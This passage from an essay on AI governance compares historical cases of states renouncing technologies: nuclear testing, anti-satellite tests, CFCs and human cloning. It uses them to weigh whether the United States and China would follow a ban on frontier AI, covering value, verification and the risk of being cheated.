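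That restraint on nuclear testing is now less secure. In *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, Lederer (2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both countries deny.

China's behaviour on nuclear testing in the 1990s may indicate how it would respond to an AI ban. A country that is behind has a reason to finish a few more tests, or training runs, before it agrees to stop. A limit that let China match the last American models would be easier for Beijing to accept, but the United States would lose its lead.

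### Destroying satellites

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a missile test. It left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and the seven people on the International Space Station took shelter in their capsules. In April 2022, the United States promised not to carry out such tests. Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea made the same promise by October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). By January 2025, 37 countries had joined the United States, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025).

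None of those 37 had ever destroyed a satellite. The pledge was meant to restrain Russia, China and India, the only countries besides the United States that have destroyed one, but none of the three has made it. When the UN General Assembly voted on the idea in December 2022, 155 countries supported it, nine voted against it, including China and Russia, and nine abstained, including India (SpaceNews, 2023).

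The United States gave up very little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* points out that satellites follow predictable paths, so a country can prove most of the technology by intercepting missiles instead. Debris from a test also endangers the testing country's own satellites. The promise covers only tests, so the United States may still develop anti-satellite weapons and use them in a war. In September 2026 it acknowledged for the first time that it has weapons in orbit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026).

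China and Russia want a treaty banning weapons in orbit, but the United States calls such a treaty unworkable. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little that it values. Beijing could easily see an American AI ban as another such offer if the ban exempted military projects or came just after American companies had pulled far ahead.

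An earlier Soviet halt had a better result. In 1983 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop launching anti-satellite weapons as long as others did the same. President Reagan's administration tested one anyway, destroying an old American satellite in September 1985. A few months later Congress barred further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union did not test either. Reagan threatened to veto a bill that continued the ban, but it lasted long enough that the Air Force cancelled the weapon in 1988. The Soviet halt worked because it gave Reagan's opponents in Congress an argument. Nobody in China has Congress's power to overrule the leadership, so an American halt would have to persuade Xi Jinping.

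### Aerosol sprays and the ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada took similar steps. The European Community went less far, cutting its use of CFCs in aerosols by 30% and capping its capacity to produce them. World production fell for a few years, then rose again as manufacturers used more CFCs in refrigeration, foam and cleaning fluids.

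Nine years passed before the main producers agreed on deep cuts. By then scientists had found the ozone hole over Antarctica, and American chemical companies had switched to supporting an international limit. They expected more regulation at home and wanted their European competitors to be bound too. A ban on AI could create the same kind of lobby, since companies that had to stop would want foreign rivals to stop as well. But they could also lobby for repeal, which would cost them less if it succeeded.

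The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It took effect once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no single small country could delay it. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the agreement, and later stopped selling CFCs to those countries or buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

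These trade limits mattered because each country that joined increased the loss from staying out. Suppose a country gains 10 by staying out and continuing to use CFCs, but would lose 15 if it were cut off from the whole world market. If members make up half of that market, it loses 7.5, which is less than it gains, so it stays out. If they make up 80%, it loses 12 and is better off joining. An agreement with enough large countries can therefore keep growing on its own.

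Trade limits alone did not persuade China and India to join the Montreal Protocol. Both wanted cheap refrigerators for their growing populations. In 1990, richer members set up a fund to help pay for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member had joined by 2009.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft AI treaty also uses trade, by denying chips to countries that don't join. CFC users could switch to another gas and still have working refrigerators, but a country that gives up frontier AI has no equally good substitute. China is also building its own chip supply. Members would probably have to offer China more than an end to the chip restrictions, such as shared access to the benefits of permitted systems.

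### Human cloning

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Dozens of countries have since banned reproductive cloning, which would create a baby with nearly the same genes as an existing person. The United States has no federal ban. The House of Representatives passed one in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against all human cloning.

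There is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a human baby. A company linked to a religious sect claimed to have done so in 2002 but never offered proof. Cloning was dangerous and unreliable. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos to get two healthy births.

Bans on human cloning are very weak evidence of what states do when they expect to gain from a technology, although supporters of a ban on AI sometimes cite cloning as proof that humanity can refuse one. The cloning bans may have deterred a few reckless doctors, but few people wanted cloned children, and no government could gain an advantage over another by producing them. A cloned soldier would take about 18 years to grow up and would be no better than the original.

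### Wider surveys, and which cases get remembered

Two research projects have looked for such cases more systematically. One is the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a group that Katja Grace co-founded. It looks for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others, so it leaves out technologies that people dropped for their own benefit.

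AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated:

- Geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented even the necessary experiments.
- Nuclear power in some countries, where local protests grew into national movements, helped by accidents elsewhere.
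- Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The group estimates that their absence cost between 100,000 and a million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic. It blames ethics boards' incentives, since a board is in far more trouble for a trial that harms someone than for a delay that harms many.

The values are rough, but they show that people forgo very large benefits. They are less useful for predicting how rivals behave. A country that cooled the planet would share most of the benefit with everyone else, so it would have less reason to hurry than a country that expects AI to make it stronger than its neighbours.

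Giving up nuclear power is the closest of the three cases to a national ban on frontier AI. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors. France kept most of its reactors, and China built many more. Acting alone was expensive but bearable for Germany because it could buy electricity from its neighbours, though it could not have bought military strength from a rival in the same way.

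In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that countries have often delayed or abandoned strategically promising technologies, even when many people thought their development was inevitable. He has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more analysis.

A long list like this can mislead, since people may have dropped some technologies only because they worked poorly or something better came along. For example, AI Impacts includes airships among its uninvestigated cases, but airlines would probably have chosen aeroplanes anyway because they were faster. The well-known successes may also be well known because they were easy, since a country's ban on something nobody badly wants lasts and historians remember it as restraint.

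These lists are also biased towards failures, because a government that decides against a weapon early leaves few records, while a violation such as the Soviet programme becomes famous. But undiscovered violations are still counted as successes. Counting successes and failures therefore gives no reliable estimate of how often rivals follow. It is more useful to ask what the countries stood to lose in each case.

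### What made other states follow

| Case | Value to the country that stopped | Ease of checking | Countries able to do it | Cost of being cheated | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Low for a nuclear power | Very hard | Many | Low to moderate | Signed a treaty; the Soviet Union broke it |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | High | Easy in the air, hard underground | Three, then four | Moderate | Stopped for less than three years |
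| Nuclear tests, 1990s | Low after hundreds of tests | Easy except for tiny explosions | Five declared, a few others | Low | All five stopped by 1996 |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Low | Very easy | Four | Low | 37 countries joined, but none of the other three testers |
| CFCs in aerosols, 1978 | Low, with cheap substitutes | Fairly easy | Dozens | Low | A few followed; nearly all joined after 1987 |
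| Human cloning | Very low | Hard | Dozens | Very low | Nobody is known to have done it |
| Frontier AI | Very high if people can control it | Large sites easy, the work inside hard | Two at present | Possibly very high | |

**Value.** Every lasting American renunciation in the table involved something the country could do without. Existing frontier AI differs because it is already worth a great deal to its owners and to armies. Superintelligence would be easier to give up than biological weapons if, as ControlAI argues, nobody could control it. Nixon gave up biological weapons after his advisers concluded they were of little use to him, and a ban on superintelligence probably requires the American and Chinese governments to conclude the same about it.

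The anti-satellite pledge is the easiest of these promises to verify, yet the rivals that have the weapons still refused to join. Easy verification helps countries keep an agreement they already want, but it doesn't give them a reason to want one. Inspectors could find the largest AI data centres about as easily as a nuclear test site, but permitted and forbidden work inside them would look alike, much as with biological weapons research. Forbidden training runs also get harder to detect as they need fewer chips each year, whereas a nuclear explosion will always shake the ground.

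An agreement between just two countries, the United States and China, would cover nearly all the leading frontier AI developers. But having few members doesn't ensure that an agreement will work. The Soviet Union was the only rival whose biological weapons greatly worried Washington, and it cheated on the ban, while the ozone agreement eventually worked with almost 200 members. A small group mainly makes an agreement quicker to reach and makes it easier to notice who has left.

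The risk of being cheated affects whether a country can safely go first. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, the United States had lost a few months of testing but still had the larger arsenal. Ukraine took a much bigger risk in 1994, when it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for promises, including Russia's, to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Moscow had always controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine may never have had a usable deterrent, but other governments have seen that the promises didn't protect it.

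If a rival cheated on an AI pause, the harm would depend on how fast it could pull ahead. At the present pace of AI progress, the United States would probably have time to resume development, as it resumed nuclear testing in 1961, but it might not if AI were rapidly improving itself. Kennedy's promises to the Senate are one model for staying ready. However, the Soviet Union had made the same kind of preparations before it broke the 1958 testing pause, so a rival could not easily tell whether such preparations were a precaution or a plan to break the pause.
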